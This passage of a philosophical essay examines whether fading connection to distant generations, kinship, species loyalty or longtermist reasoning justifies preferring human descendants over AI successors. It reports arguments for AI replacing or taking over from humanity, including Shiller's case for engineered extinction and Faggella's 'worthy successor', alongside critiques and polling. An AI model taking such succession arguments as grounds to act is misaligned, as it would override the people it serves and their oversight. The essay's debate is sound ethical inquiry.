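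The size of the floor also affects how much we should do for the distant future. On the lowest cost estimate Lloyd considers, $3,500 spent on reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology would add 500 lives in expectation, nearly all of them far in the future. The same sum given to a malaria charity would save about one life soon. If the floor were clearly below one five-hundredth, the malaria charity would be the better choice, and Lloyd finds a floor that low reasonably plausible.

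### Whether nearness matters in itself

To explain why nearness in time should matter, Lloyd introduces a "region of moral concern", which is everything a person can still affect, given that no influence can reach the past or travel faster than light. The woman in the bunker shares almost all of her region with the first town's residents five days from now. She shares less of it with the second missile's victims, who will be unable to affect the seventy years before it fires. Lloyd suggests that sharing so much of a moral burden creates a special obligation, somewhat as friendship does.

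This lets him answer those who ask why distance in time should matter if distance in space does not. Suppose two people, one next door and the other on the far side of the world, will die at the same moment unless we act. Each person's region lies entirely inside ours, and the two regions are the same size, so we share as much with one person as with the other.

Lloyd admits that he can't yet define the degree of overlap precisely, since the future may have no end. His explanation also leaves out anyone who can be harmed but has no duties, such as a baby. The parents in the first town would get extra weight for being near in time, but their baby would not.

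The relation Lloyd describes does not depend on memories, values or descent. If an AI that started running next week were a moral agent, it would share far more of our region than any human in the year one million, and other things being equal, we would have a stronger duty to save the AI. Robust Temporalism therefore does not support favouring distant humans over AIs.

Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that shared regions matter in this way. They ask why Lloyd looks at what people could affect rather than the duties they actually share. If actual duties were what counted, a divorced man who could save only one person from a fire might have to choose his ex-wife over their daughter, because he and his ex-wife share duties to their children. Lloyd told them he focused on possibility partly to avoid cases like this.

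But people alive today might have owned slaves, and would then have shared a duty, which no later generation could share, to pay those slaves reparations. Beard and Kaczmarek find it absurd that this mere possibility should strengthen what people today owe one another. The objection seems serious, because most things in anyone's region are things they will never have a duty to do anything about.

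Beard and Kaczmarek still think we should be less concerned about later people's welfare, for a different reason. Only people alive now can help people alive now, whereas later people can get help both from us and from each other. If everyone cared equally about everyone they could affect, later people would receive more care in total. They compare this to a mining accident in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel that rescuers can pass through only from A to B. A rescuer in A who can help only one miner should choose someone in A, because nobody in B can get there.

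The example is persuasive, but the two groups of miners are trapped at the same time. The rescuer's reason is that people in A have fewer potential helpers, and we can account for that without considering when people live. Beard and Kaczmarek partly concede this. They say the best response to each argument for discounting, taken alone, may be to discount for something other than time, though they think the arguments are stronger together.

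Their reason also fails when later people can't help themselves. If we buried waste that nobody could ever make safe, or irreversibly handed power to AIs, people in later centuries would be like miners in shaft B with no rescuers of their own.

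## Deciding how much special ties may add

Most parents do more for their own children than for other people's, and few of us think they are wrong to. The last of the six arguments for discounting that Parfit considered starts from this fact. He called it the Argument from Special Relations in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, and returned to it in *Reasons and Persons* and in his 1992 paper with Cowen. The next people to be born will be our children, and according to common sense, we should give their welfare special weight. We may think the same about their children, to a lesser degree, and so on down the generations.

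The date of an effect is a better stand-in for kinship than for wealth or probability, since our grandchildren can't all be born before all of our children. Parfit still thought that kinship could not justify an ordinary discount rate. Such a rate keeps reducing the weight of later effects toward zero, whereas a discount for kinship should "level off". Effects on our children should perhaps concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but he doubted that effects on the fifteenth generation should concern us more than effects on the sixteenth. We owe some concern even to strangers, and we owe our descendants at least as much.

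He also thought that special ties make no difference when an act would cause grave harm. Suppose the American government wants to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere and expects the fallout to kill several people. It may normally put its own citizens first, but that doesn't entitle it to move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners die instead.

This view combines two kinds of concern. Impartial concern is the weight we owe to anyone whose life can go well or badly, whatever their tie to us. Partial concern is the extra weight we give to some people because of a special tie, and only this extra weight shrinks from one generation to the next.

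### Mogensen's defence of discounting for kinship

Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, named this view "discounting for kinship" and defended it against Parfit. (Economists use δ for the rate of pure time preference. The title comes from the economist Nicholas Stern, who thought this was the only ethical argument for a positive rate that had "some traction".) People often object that discounting treats later people as less important. In a working paper with the same title, Mogensen replies that he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people have a lower moral status or that everybody should put her first. Similarly, we could care more about our children than about people five centuries from now and still regard both as moral equals.

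He uses "kinship" to mean whatever relationships give people who recognise each other as family a reason to favour one another. He takes no position on whether these include biological ties, so his view does not exclude adopted children.

Mogensen rejects Parfit's claim about grave harms. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you could turn it onto a side track where it would kill one. Many people think you may turn it. If the one person is your own child, you seem to have a much stronger reason not to. Lloyd reports a similar intuition that we would have to save more lives to justify sacrificing a friend than sacrificing a stranger.

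These examples show that a tie can strengthen our duty not to harm the people we are tied to, but not that it permits us to harm other people instead, which was the issue in Parfit's example. If the trolley were heading for your child, it would be much less clear that you could turn it onto a stranger. We can therefore accept part of each side's view and say that special ties may add to what we owe our descendants without weakening anyone else's protection from harm.

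Mogensen adds that the idea of harm is hard to apply to the distant future, because large policies change which people are later born. On some accounts, a policy can't harm people who would never have existed without it. If AIs replaced humanity in 2100, the people they replaced could complain that we had harmed them, but the humans of the year one million could not, because they would never exist.

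Mogensen agrees with Parfit that the discount has to level off. A discount that levels off can lead to reversals like those Lloyd accepted, which economists usually want to avoid. Mogensen argues that these reversals are a fault only within a single outlook. I am inconsistent if I both believe and deny something, but if I believe it and you deny it, we simply disagree. Successive generations are different people with different children to care about, so we shouldn't expect them to rank every plan the same way.

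### How quickly the extra weight disappears

If we give a stranger's welfare a weight of 1, we can write the view as a formula:

weight = 1 + k × r^n

Here k is the extra weight we give our own generation, r is the share of it that each generation keeps from the one before, and n is the number of generations from us. With k = 9 and r = 0.5, a child gets 5.5, a grandchild 3.25 and someone in the tenth generation 1.009. An AI successor with no special tie to us gets 1 if its life can go well or badly, and 0 if it can't. So by the tenth generation, 250 years from now, a human would get less than 1% more weight than an AI with welfare, which is a far smaller difference than the one between an AI with welfare and an AI without it.

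Half is a natural first guess for r, since a child gets half of its DNA from each parent, though kinship in Mogensen's sense need not follow DNA. Choosing k is harder, but one of Mogensen's calculations helps to limit it. Suppose we discounted the welfare of people 500 years from now by 1.5% a year, the rate used by the climate economist William Nordhaus. One of us would then count for as much as 1,710 of them. But our descendants can't count for less than living strangers, so we would also have to value one of us above 1,710 strangers alive today. Mogensen finds this "clan loyalty" excessive.

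The comparison is useful because most of us have clearer intuitions about living people than about people in different centuries. Mogensen suggests the weight of later people should never fall below 1/500 of our own, which means k in the formula can be at most 499.

| Generation | Years from now | k = 9, r = 0.5 | k = 9, r = 0.9 | k = 499, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 500 |
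| 1 | 25 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 250.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 3.25 | 8.29 | 125.75 |
| 3 | 75 | 2.125 | 7.56 | 63.4 |
| 10 | 250 | 1.009 | 4.14 | 1.49 |
| 20 | 500 | 1.00001 | 2.09 | 1.0005 |
| 40,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even the largest k delays the levelling off only a little. With r = 0.5, the weight comes within 1% of a stranger's after ten generations if k is 9, and after 16 generations, or 400 years, if k is 499. The value of r matters more. With k = 9, the weight takes about 1,600 years to come that close at r = 0.9 and about 17,000 years at r = 0.99, which is still less than 2% of a million years.

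Kinship makes the biggest difference early on. If AIs took over around 2100, the humans they displaced would belong to roughly the third generation, and in the first of these examples those humans' welfare would count about twice as much as the AIs'. Special ties to our families can therefore support objecting to a handover this century, but not preferring humans in the year one million.

Riedener points out in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that nobody can be less closely related to their own descendants than to a completely unrelated person alive now. He finds the same limit in gratitude, friendship and the duty to compensate people we have harmed. He adds that it would also apply to psychological connectedness, even if we thought of humanity as one person planning for its own future.

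Riedener still thinks we should care less about people in the far future than about living strangers, for reasons unrelated to kinship, one of which is authenticity. He imagines Leah, who teaches Zen but finds meditation tedious and feels at home only in her dance classes. She has built her life around something whose value she doesn't really appreciate. He thinks we would be like her if we cared as much about lives in the very distant future as about lives today, because we have hardly any idea what those lives would be like. People might, for example, enjoy performances in which magnets of different sizes move around them.

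If Riedener is right, a distant human's weight could fall below 1. But so could the weight of an AI with equally unfamiliar pleasures, and he allows that our descendants might have become AI by then. Floris (2026) also challenges the minimum, arguing that distant future people have some moral status now, as "expected persons", but not equal status. AIs that nobody has built yet could hardly be more than that either. Neither argument gives distant humans an advantage over AIs.

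### Kinship for humanity as a whole

The formula treats "our descendants" as one group, but each of us will be an ancestor of only some of them. Someone with a dozen great-grandchildren alive in 2100 would be a stranger to billions of other people alive then. Kinship would give that person no more reason to favour those billions than to favour AIs.

Mogensen found the same gap in climate policy. People in rich countries can help the poor in other countries today or protect those countries' future inhabitants from climate change. Most people in rich countries are unrelated to either group, so kinship gives them no reason to favor today's poor.

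He suggests that everyone now alive may have reasons of partiality as a group, an idea he calls "global collectivism". In his example, Hiroko's son Kasei and Nadezhda's daughter Nikki are drowning, and so is Zoya, a stranger to all of them. Neither mother can save anyone alone, but together they can save two. It seems clear that they should save Kasei and Nikki. Yet neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to Zoya. Only the two mothers together have a reason to choose that pair. Similarly, all of us together might have more reason to care about the next generation, who are our children, than about later ones.

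The example may not require a shared reason, since each mother could help to save the other's child in return for help with her own. Mogensen also leaves open whether the group consists of every living person or only of states, such as those that have signed a climate treaty. Billions of unorganised people have no procedure for making decisions together, so it is doubtful that they form an agent. They can't simply take over a mother's reason either, because no group that Hiroko belongs to is Kasei's parent. Even if the group ought to do something, it may not follow that each member ought to do their part.

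Humanity as a whole has no living strangers to compare with its descendants, so global collectivism seems to remove the limit on k. Mogensen credits Alex Dietz with pointing out that this lack of strangers is an accident. We might have discovered humans on another planet, and that discovery shouldn't change how much we may favour ourselves over our descendants. AIs whose lives could go well or badly might become real strangers of this kind, and humanity would then have to decide how far it could favour its own members over them.

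Much of this partiality may also be optional. A parent can buy a child an expensive present, or buy a cheap one and give the difference to children in extreme poverty. Common sense permits both, even though buying the expensive present in effect gives the child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times the weight of a stranger's. Mogensen concludes that we have to favour closer relatives somewhat, but much less than we are allowed to. If only one of the nine units of k were compulsory, we would have to give a child a weight of at least 1.5 and a grandchild at least 1.25.

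We may choose not to give our descendants most of the extra weight that kinship allows, so its full weight can't show that a future with AI successors would be wrong. But we can make that choice only for ourselves. An AI developer who is content to see AIs displace his own grandchildren has no right to make it for other families.

### Shared descent

The formula assumes that ties fade, but descent itself doesn't.

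Descent also spreads through a population. The number of places in a person's family tree doubles with each generation back, from two parents to four grandparents to eight great-grandparents. At 33 generations, or about 825 years ago, it reaches 8.6 billion. Far fewer people were alive then, so the same people must fill many places, and different people's trees overlap. In simple models of a mixing population, everyone who lived long enough ago is an ancestor of either everyone alive now or nobody alive now. Likewise, if a woman alive today has a line that survives, and people keep mixing, she will eventually be an ancestor of every human being.

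This would fill the gap that led Mogensen to global collectivism, because anyone with descendants in the distant future would be an ancestor of everyone alive then. But the tie would be extremely weak by that point. Along any one line, a tenth-generation descendant gets on average less than a thousandth of their DNA from a given ancestor. After a few dozen generations, most of the woman's descendants would carry none of her DNA.

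Parfit counted birds among his relatives, which shows how a tie can be real without being important. The birds qualify because the relatives of his relatives are always his relatives too. We could exclude them by saying that "tenth cousins ten times removed" aren't really relatives, but we would then lose the profound truth that all the higher animals are literally related to us. If we keep that truth, we have to accept that the birds are, in a superficial sense, as much his relatives as his own children are.

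Someone who wants to favour the human line could avoid this difficulty by counting only descendants. Birds share ancestors with us but don't descend from us, and neither do AIs in the ordinary sense, even if Hanson calls them descendants. Descent picks out exactly the human line, however far it runs. But it is hard to see why descent should matter by itself. If our descendants evolved into animals much like badgers, they would still be our descendants, but few of us would think this gave them a better claim to run the world than an AI that cared about what we care about.

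To test whether descent matters among living people, Riedener supposes that half of humanity came from aliens who were exactly like humans and arrived here long ago. Many of us would then be unrelated to our neighbours, but he thinks we would still owe them considerable care. I doubt that anyone would want to exclude these neighbours' grandchildren from the future either. We may value our distant descendants because we expect them to be like people we know.

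AIs could become kin in Mogensen's wide sense if people recognised them as family, as they do with adopted children. This kinship would depend on relationships between particular people and particular AIs, and would presumably fade over generations as other family ties do.

### Loyalty to the human species

Belonging to the human species is another tie that might not fade. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended its importance in "The Human Prejudice", against critics who compare favouring humans to racism or sexism. He said their view is an attempt "to project human attitudes onto the universe", according to the University of Oregon's notice for his lecture, *The Human Prejudice*.

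In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) reconstructs and defends Williams's argument. Williams thought that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. People who favour humans therefore don't have to claim that humans matter more in absolute terms, only that they matter more to us. Critics often say that we should value abilities such as rationality and self-awareness instead of species. If they value these because they matter to us, Williams could reply that being human matters to us too. If they think the world is simply better for containing such abilities, he thought they were imagining that the universe favours us.

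Williams then described aliens who are wiser and better than us and who conclude that the world would improve if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. He suspected that people who care only about abilities might have to side with the aliens. Others could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might defend its culture against outsiders who wanted to dominate or absorb it. He knew that group loyalties can lead to lies and violence, but he thought this loyalty was coherent and already part of our ethics.

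Two of his critics reached conclusions that would also allow some forms of AI succession. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu wrote that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". Peter Singer thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find that removing us was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. But if it were the only way, he said, we should do what is right rather than side with our species, just as we shouldn't side with our tribe when it is wrong.

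*Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of teaching notes on the essay, raises a simpler objection. Some group loyalties are admirable and others shameful, so we need to know why loyalty to humans is acceptable. Williams pointed out that racists and sexists have usually offered false justifications, such as claims about intelligence, whereas people who favour humans seldom offer any further reason. Savulescu answered that a racist could also treat race as a reason that needs no support. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes work, and that Williams admitted the difference didn't prove favouring humans innocent. Savulescu's objection seems right as far as it goes, since a loyalty doesn't become acceptable because nobody tries to justify it.

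Williams also held that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about. His defence therefore works for people who feel loyal to humanity or could come to feel that way. It doesn't show that someone is mistaken if they would still prefer AI successors after careful thought.

How long this tie would last depends on what "human" means. Savulescu takes species membership to be a matter of genetics or the ability to interbreed, and calls it arbitrary. AIs would fail that test, and our descendants in the year one million might too. In that case the tie would end when they became a different species, rather than fading gradually.

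Grau replies that Williams meant the everyday idea of a human being, which is older than genetics. Savulescu had imagined that we discovered half of the population was silicon-based, and expected that we wouldn't be very bothered. Grau agrees, but thinks this is because we would still consider those people human. If so, silicon alone doesn't prevent an AI from being human in the everyday sense. But the people in the example had always lived among us, and present AI systems have not lived human lives. A distant descendant with no body and none of our concerns might be no more human in this sense than an AI.

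The everyday idea may give no definite answer in such cases. People developed it in a world where each generation looked much like the last. The philosopher Sophie-Grace Chappell, whom Grau quotes, defends treating humans as a single group "at least for creatures like us", whose experience covers decades and rarely centuries, let alone the millions of years in which new species form.

So neither meaning reliably includes all our distant descendants while excluding every possible AI. Descent does, but the example of the badgers suggests that descent matters little without some likeness.

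Williams's example applies more clearly to the near future. The people who resist his aliens are defending themselves and a way of life they share, and humans facing an AI takeover in 2100 could say the same. But none of us shares a way of life with the humans of the year one million.

Grau doesn't try to settle how much species membership should count, and he allows that a non-human could in some circumstances have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's. But if the tie of shared species lasted, even a small extra weight for it would add up, just as a floor under connection would. With k = 9, r = 0.5 and generations of equal size, kinship adds 9 units of weight in total over all later generations. An extra 0.01 for every human, simply for being human, would add 400 units over 40,000 generations. A defender of distant humans therefore gains much more by showing that a weak tie lasts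 than by showing that our tie to our children is strong.

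## Checking the result against concern for the distant future

Longtermists think people in the year one million should already matter to us. Their lives could go well or badly, there could be an enormous number of them, and what we do now could affect how they live or whether they exist.

William MacAskill calculates how many people would live in the future if humanity lasted about a million years in all, like a typical mammal species, and the population stayed at its present size. Another eighty trillion people would live in the remaining 700,000 years, ten thousand for each person alive today.

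In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state the view more exactly, as the claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. Their main example is a society deciding how to spend its money. They treat the good that a sum can do through malaria nets as a rough upper limit on the good it can do in the near future, and argue that it can do more for the far future in expectation. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the argument works even if the far future includes only what happens more than a hundred years from now. A small chance of a very long future is enough to make the expected number of future lives huge. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for the billion years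 that the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion lives per century, that number is at least 100 trillion.

The moral premise of this case, as Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put it in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, is that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. The case does not appeal to any connection between us and people in the distant future. If we learned that people in the year one million would speak no language descended from ours and would never have heard of us, a longtermist would have no reason to care less about whether they suffered.

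The case doesn't require them to be human either. Greaves and MacAskill count the "sentient beings in the future of human-originating civilisation", which would include any human-built AI that could feel pleasure or pain. According to the institute's summary, any serious chance that we will create digital sentience further increases the expected number of lives. Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, also includes "digital persons" in a model of the future population, assuming that some of humanity's morally relevant successors may be digital.

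Counting such beings means that longtermists who object to AI successors for lack of connection are using a standard that plays no part in their reasons for caring about distant humans. One can count such beings without recommending that they replace us.

### A dilemma about connection

If a being must be connected to us before we have reason to care about its welfare, and connection fades as the argument supposes, then we have no reason to care about the welfare of either humans in the year one million or the AIs. If connection isn't required, a lack of it can't be a reason to care less about AIs.

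The first option would remove most of the longtermist case. MacAskill's eighty trillion people would make up 28,000 generations of nearly 2.9 billion each. If we weighted each generation by its connection to us, and that connection fell by a tenth per generation, the eighty trillion would count for about as much as 29 billion people. A slower decline would keep more of the case, but nobody knows how fast connection fades.

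Some people would accept this result. They care about their grandchildren, and perhaps their grandchildren's grandchildren, but have never claimed to care about people in the year one million. The dilemma gives them no reason to change their minds about AI. It is a problem only for those who want to keep a strong concern for distant humans and also reject AIs as unconnected.

On an intermediate view, everyone has some claim on us and connection adds to it, as kinship does. This view helps little here, because what connection adds almost disappears over a million years unless some tie lasts.

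### How we treat beings and which beings we create

The second half of the dilemma is sound as a claim about how much a being's welfare counts once it exists. Whether we should bring about that being instead of another is a separate question.

Suppose a couple could have a child of their own, or could spend the same money helping strangers to have a child who would probably be happier. Most of us think they are free to have their own. They can do so without thinking that the strangers' child would matter less. If they found that child drowning, they would still have to rescue it. Their tie to their own child affects whom they may choose to create, but not what they owe to a child who already exists.

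Nina Panickssery takes a similar position in the essay *why i am not a successionist*. She agrees that a definition of value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify, but she objects to AI succession because of "a preference toward my own kind". She prefers her family to random people with similar traits, and would not sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

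Panickssery describes this preference as hardwired by biology. One reader replied that he also had a hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him, which he worked hard to set aside. His example shows that a biological origin doesn't justify a preference. Another reader answered that we can keep the impulses that don't sabotage our other aims. But the first reader thought that favouring humans did conflict with his other aims, which included the happiness of every kind of being. Panickssery expects strangers to agree that everyone has a right to prefer their own family, but not to prefer hers to theirs.

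Like the couple's reason, hers applies most clearly to the next generation. We can influence whether that generation is human, but it will face the same choice about its own successors, so nobody alive today will choose who lives in the year one million.

Some people also think we never have a duty to create a being for its own sake, since a being that never exists can't miss anything. On this view, we would have no duty to create happy AIs or to ensure that there are people in the year one million, so it gives distant humans no advantage over AIs. Many longtermists reject the view because it would weaken the case for preventing extinction.

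### The case for replacing us

An impartial view can lead from the welfare of AIs to the conclusion that they should take our place. The idea that artificial successors could be a good replacement for humans is older than today's AI, and *AI Successors Worth Creating?* traces it to the roboticist Hans Moravec and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. The philosopher Derek Shiller gave it a short and unusually direct defence. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, reasons roughly as follows:

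1. If we could make the world much better for future generations without giving up much ourselves, we would have a strong moral reason to do it.
2. Before very long, we may well be able to build intelligent artificial creatures and decide for ourselves what their bodies and minds are like.
3. We could give these creatures better lives than humans have, so a world that devoted its resources to them would be significantly better.
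4. So we should engineer our own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them.

Connection doesn't appear in any of these steps. Shiller's argument also goes much further than the argument from fading connection, which recommends nothing.

The first premise is attractive partly because of the words "future generations". We normally improve the world for future generations by giving them cleaner air or less debt. Under Shiller's proposal, the human generations who would otherwise have lived would never exist. Shiller could answer that large policies always change who will live later, so a cleaner world also goes mostly to people who would not otherwise have existed. That is a fair answer, but it means the reason for replacement has to be that a world with better lives is a better world, whoever lives them, and not that anyone would be better off than they would otherwise have been.

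Even on that assumption, replacement would be a gamble. Suppose that a human future would contain eighty trillion lives worth one unit each, and an AI future the same number worth 1.1 units each. If this were certain, replacement would gain eight trillion units. Taking one unit from each of the eight billion people alive today would cancel only a thousandth of that gain. In a purely impartial sum, future gains can therefore easily outweigh losses to everyone now living.

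But if the AIs had no experiences, nobody's life would go well in that future. With these figures, replacement is worth more in expectation only if the chance that AIs have welfare is above 91%. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts from AI research, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median estimate was a 90% chance that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The chance that the AIs that succeeded us would have such experience must be lower, since they could lack it even if such systems are possible.

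Doubt about whether AIs would be conscious is a much weaker reason to prefer a human future if the potential gains are larger. If a future of conscious AIs would contain a hundred times as much welfare as a human one, a chance of just over 1% that the AIs are conscious would be enough to give the AI future higher expected welfare. But this assumes that the AIs' lives would be good. Conscious AIs could be miserable, and a hundred times as many miserable lives would be a catastrophe.

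Some people might value an AI civilisation for its works, such as its mathematics or music, even if nobody experienced them. Few defenders of AI succession seem to rely on this view. A reader of Panickssery's essay who had followed the arguments of several defenders, including the physicist Guillaume Verdon, reported that they expected sentient AI and would be unhappy with a future without sentience.

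Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, explicitly bases his version of succession on consciousness. He hosts events and a podcast, The Trajectory, about what he calls a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence that deserves to steer the future beyond humanity. Sigal Samuel described his symposium of September 2025 in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss we can't imagine, we should let it. Not all his guests want machines to replace people, and one took a worthy successor to be a wiser civilisation that used AI as a set of tools.

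On Faggella's argument, successors need not resemble their predecessors, but it matters a great deal whether they feel anything, and at present nobody can check. A researcher from a major AI company, sitting beside Samuel after the talks, gave a different reason for accepting human extinction. He said that because AIs had learned from human text, the human spirit would in some sense live on. This reason appeals to the wide relation discussed earlier. It might still hold if AIs turned out to feel nothing, but it would lose most of its force if later AIs kept little of what the first ones had learned. Faggella's reason would still hold in that case.

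A longtermist who found replacement attractive would still have good reason to wait. A delay of 1,000 years would take up only about 0.14% of a future 700,000 years long. If we could use that time to find out whether AIs are conscious, the delay would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of a good outcome by less than one percent. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, adds that humans are far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually and together. A handover that a much wiser humanity chose after reflection would be very different from one driven by competition between companies. Kulveit also warns that we understand consciousness, meaning and value so poorly that replacing humanity could irreversibly destroy things we haven't yet identified.

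### Attachment to humanity's future

Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, gives a reason to care about humanity's survival that doesn't depend on adding up welfare. In *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks us to imagine that we will live out our normal lives but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. In a second example, from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile. Nobody dies early, but the people now alive will be the last.

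Scheffler thinks many of our activities would come to seem pointless in either case. This is obvious for a scientist working on a cancer treatment that will take fifty years to develop. He suspects the same of much art, scholarship and political work, and perhaps of simpler pleasures. If he is right, much of what we value in our own lives depends on our confidence that other people will live after us. In the infertility example, nobody kills anyone and no later person suffers, yet most of us would be appalled. So it seems we are attached to humanity's future for its own sake, and this attachment is a reason to preserve that future.

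AIs might satisfy the attachment for some projects. A mathematician in the infertile world could be glad that AIs would go on working on her problem. The cancer researcher could not be consoled in the same way, because AIs would not need a cure for cancer. A grandmother who wanted her family's recipes to last would also need successors who could eat the food. Lavazza and Vilaça propose AI heirs for a world of this kind, in which humanity is about to end anyway. Even Panickssery thinks we should try to build a worthy successor if extinction is nearly inevitable. She objects to people who would choose one when our descendants could have lived.

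This kind of attachment seems to weaken with distance. Scheffler discusses Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because an end that far away is no reason to stop doing homework. If we learned that humanity would end in a million years, we might be sad, but most of us would probably carry on, and the cancer researcher would go back to work.

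Scheffler's reason can apply in every generation, even as later generations' connection to us fades. If humans in the year one million are anything like us, they will depend on the generation after them as we depend on ours. An AI takeover would deprive them of that generation, which would be a loss to them whether or not they had ever heard of us. The reason would disappear only if some later generation stopped being attached to its own successors, or was content for them to be AIs. Our attachment would then give us little ground for objecting on its behalf.

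### Whether people alive now may refuse

Even if a future with AI successors would be better by every impartial measure, it would not follow that we have to let them replace us. Greaves and MacAskill distinguish the claim that an option is best from the claim that we should choose it, and defend a version of strong longtermism about each. Many people accept something like the first claim but reject the second, at least when the best option would require them to give up nearly everything. For example, most of us would not blame someone for refusing to die so that two strangers could live.

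Samuel refuses for a different reason. When someone proposes to let a more valuable species take our place, Samuel asks who it would be more valuable to, since value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us". This resembles Bernard Williams's reply to people who judge from the point of view of the universe. Samuel also concedes that successionists are right not to expect humans to look the same in a thousand or a million years. Samuel thinks older forms of humanism have no good answer to this, because they locate human value in traits they treat as fixed.

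Both points seem right, but the concession limits how far the first applies. People alive today are valuable to themselves, but people in the year one million presumably will be too, as would AIs that had any concern for their own lives. If "us" means those now living, Samuel's reason covers us, our children and perhaps a few more generations. To extend it to our distant descendants, we would have to say what makes them part of "us", and after so much change it would be hard to name anything about them that no AI could share.

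Opinion polls suggest that most Americans would reject a future run by AI. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 people, chosen to represent American adults. The poll asked about the futures that AI companies describe as success, not about ones in which everybody dies. Of respondents, 67% viewed a future run by AI negatively, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control.

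People are also wary of sentient AI, the kind that would have the best claim to succeed us. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that 69% of respondents in a nationally representative American survey supported a ban on sentient AI in 2023. In the Blue Rose poll, 72% opposed legal rights for AI. Someone can consistently oppose creating sentient AIs and still think we must treat them well if they exist, but these figures don't show how many people hold both views.

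The most relevant question here is how people compare replacement by AI with gradual change in humans themselves, and nobody appears to have asked it. The nearest evidence is about extinction in general and comes from *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked three groups whether it would be bad if humans went extinct within the next 100 years.

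| Sample | People | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first survey | 185 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China | 143 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, second survey | 251 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

Most respondents had in mind a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering, so we can learn little from their answers about a peaceful replacement. On average, they still considered extinction bad when it involved no suffering. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. AI successors might preserve the progress, and a peaceful transition might avoid the pain. The main reason left would then be the duty to future generations, and respondents were presumably thinking of human generations.

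An earlier American study of 183 people, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), found that 78% considered extinction bad. Those who expected a better future tended to consider extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51. We would expect this if people care partly about how good later lives would be. Someone who cared only about closeness would have no reason to consider extinction worse because they expected a better future.

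Parfit's example of a popular war of aggression showed that a majority can be wrong, but that majority wanted to harm other people. A majority that declines to be replaced is defending its own place in the world, and it harms nobody who exists. A poll still can't show that an AI future would be worse, but it is good evidence that bringing one about would mean overriding most of the people affected.

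Views among people who work on AI differ greatly from those in the polls. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI, and that support is even more common inside the AI companies. This is one observer's estimate, and it concerns handover, in which humans live on.

Kulveit suggests that such ideas spread among people close to AI because they are comforting. These people want to see themselves as good, yet many of them are speeding up a technology that they know might end humanity. They may also be sad at the thought that human achievements will stop mattering. A story in which AI is our rightful successor and its builders are heroes eases both the conflict and the sadness. Kulveit expects comforting ideas to spread whether or not they are true, often by reusing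 familiar ones, such as that AIs are our children or that preferring humans is bigotry.

The argument from fading connection could spread for the same reason, since it makes a painful loss look like one we had already accepted. That is a reason to examine the argument more carefully, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong, and Kulveit deliberately sets aside the question of truth. One critic replied that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a very similar essay about people who worry about AI safety. The criticism seems fair. Kulveit later described somewhat overlapping concerns about how ideas of AI doom spread.

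Kulveit answers the successionists briefly in an appendix, arguing that most humans want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery, and neither would be right. Kulveit also argues that people alive now have no right to decide this for all the humans who might live later, or against the wishes of the ancestors who struggled to get us here.

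The first of these arguments is by far the strongest. It is about protecting people who exist, and it would apply equally if our successors were a superior race of biological humans. The argument from potential people can also be used to support creating AI successors, because by refusing to create them we would be deciding for all the AIs who might have lived. The appeal to our ancestors relies on a tie that has itself faded. Most of those generations lived before writing, and we can only guess what they would have wanted.

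### Gradual change and sudden replacement

Panickssery would accept extremely gradual improvement in our descendants if each generation came from the one before and endorsed the change, so that no one was replaced at any particular moment. She compares this to our evolution from chimpanzees (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them). She contrasts it with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet.

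The llamas might be better than we are, and the chimps might have been no less connected to them than to us, having at least lived alongside them. So Panickssery's objection is to how the llamas took over, and nothing we could learn about humans in the year one million would change that. She can agree that those humans will share nothing with us and still prefer them to AI successors, provided they came about in an acceptable way.

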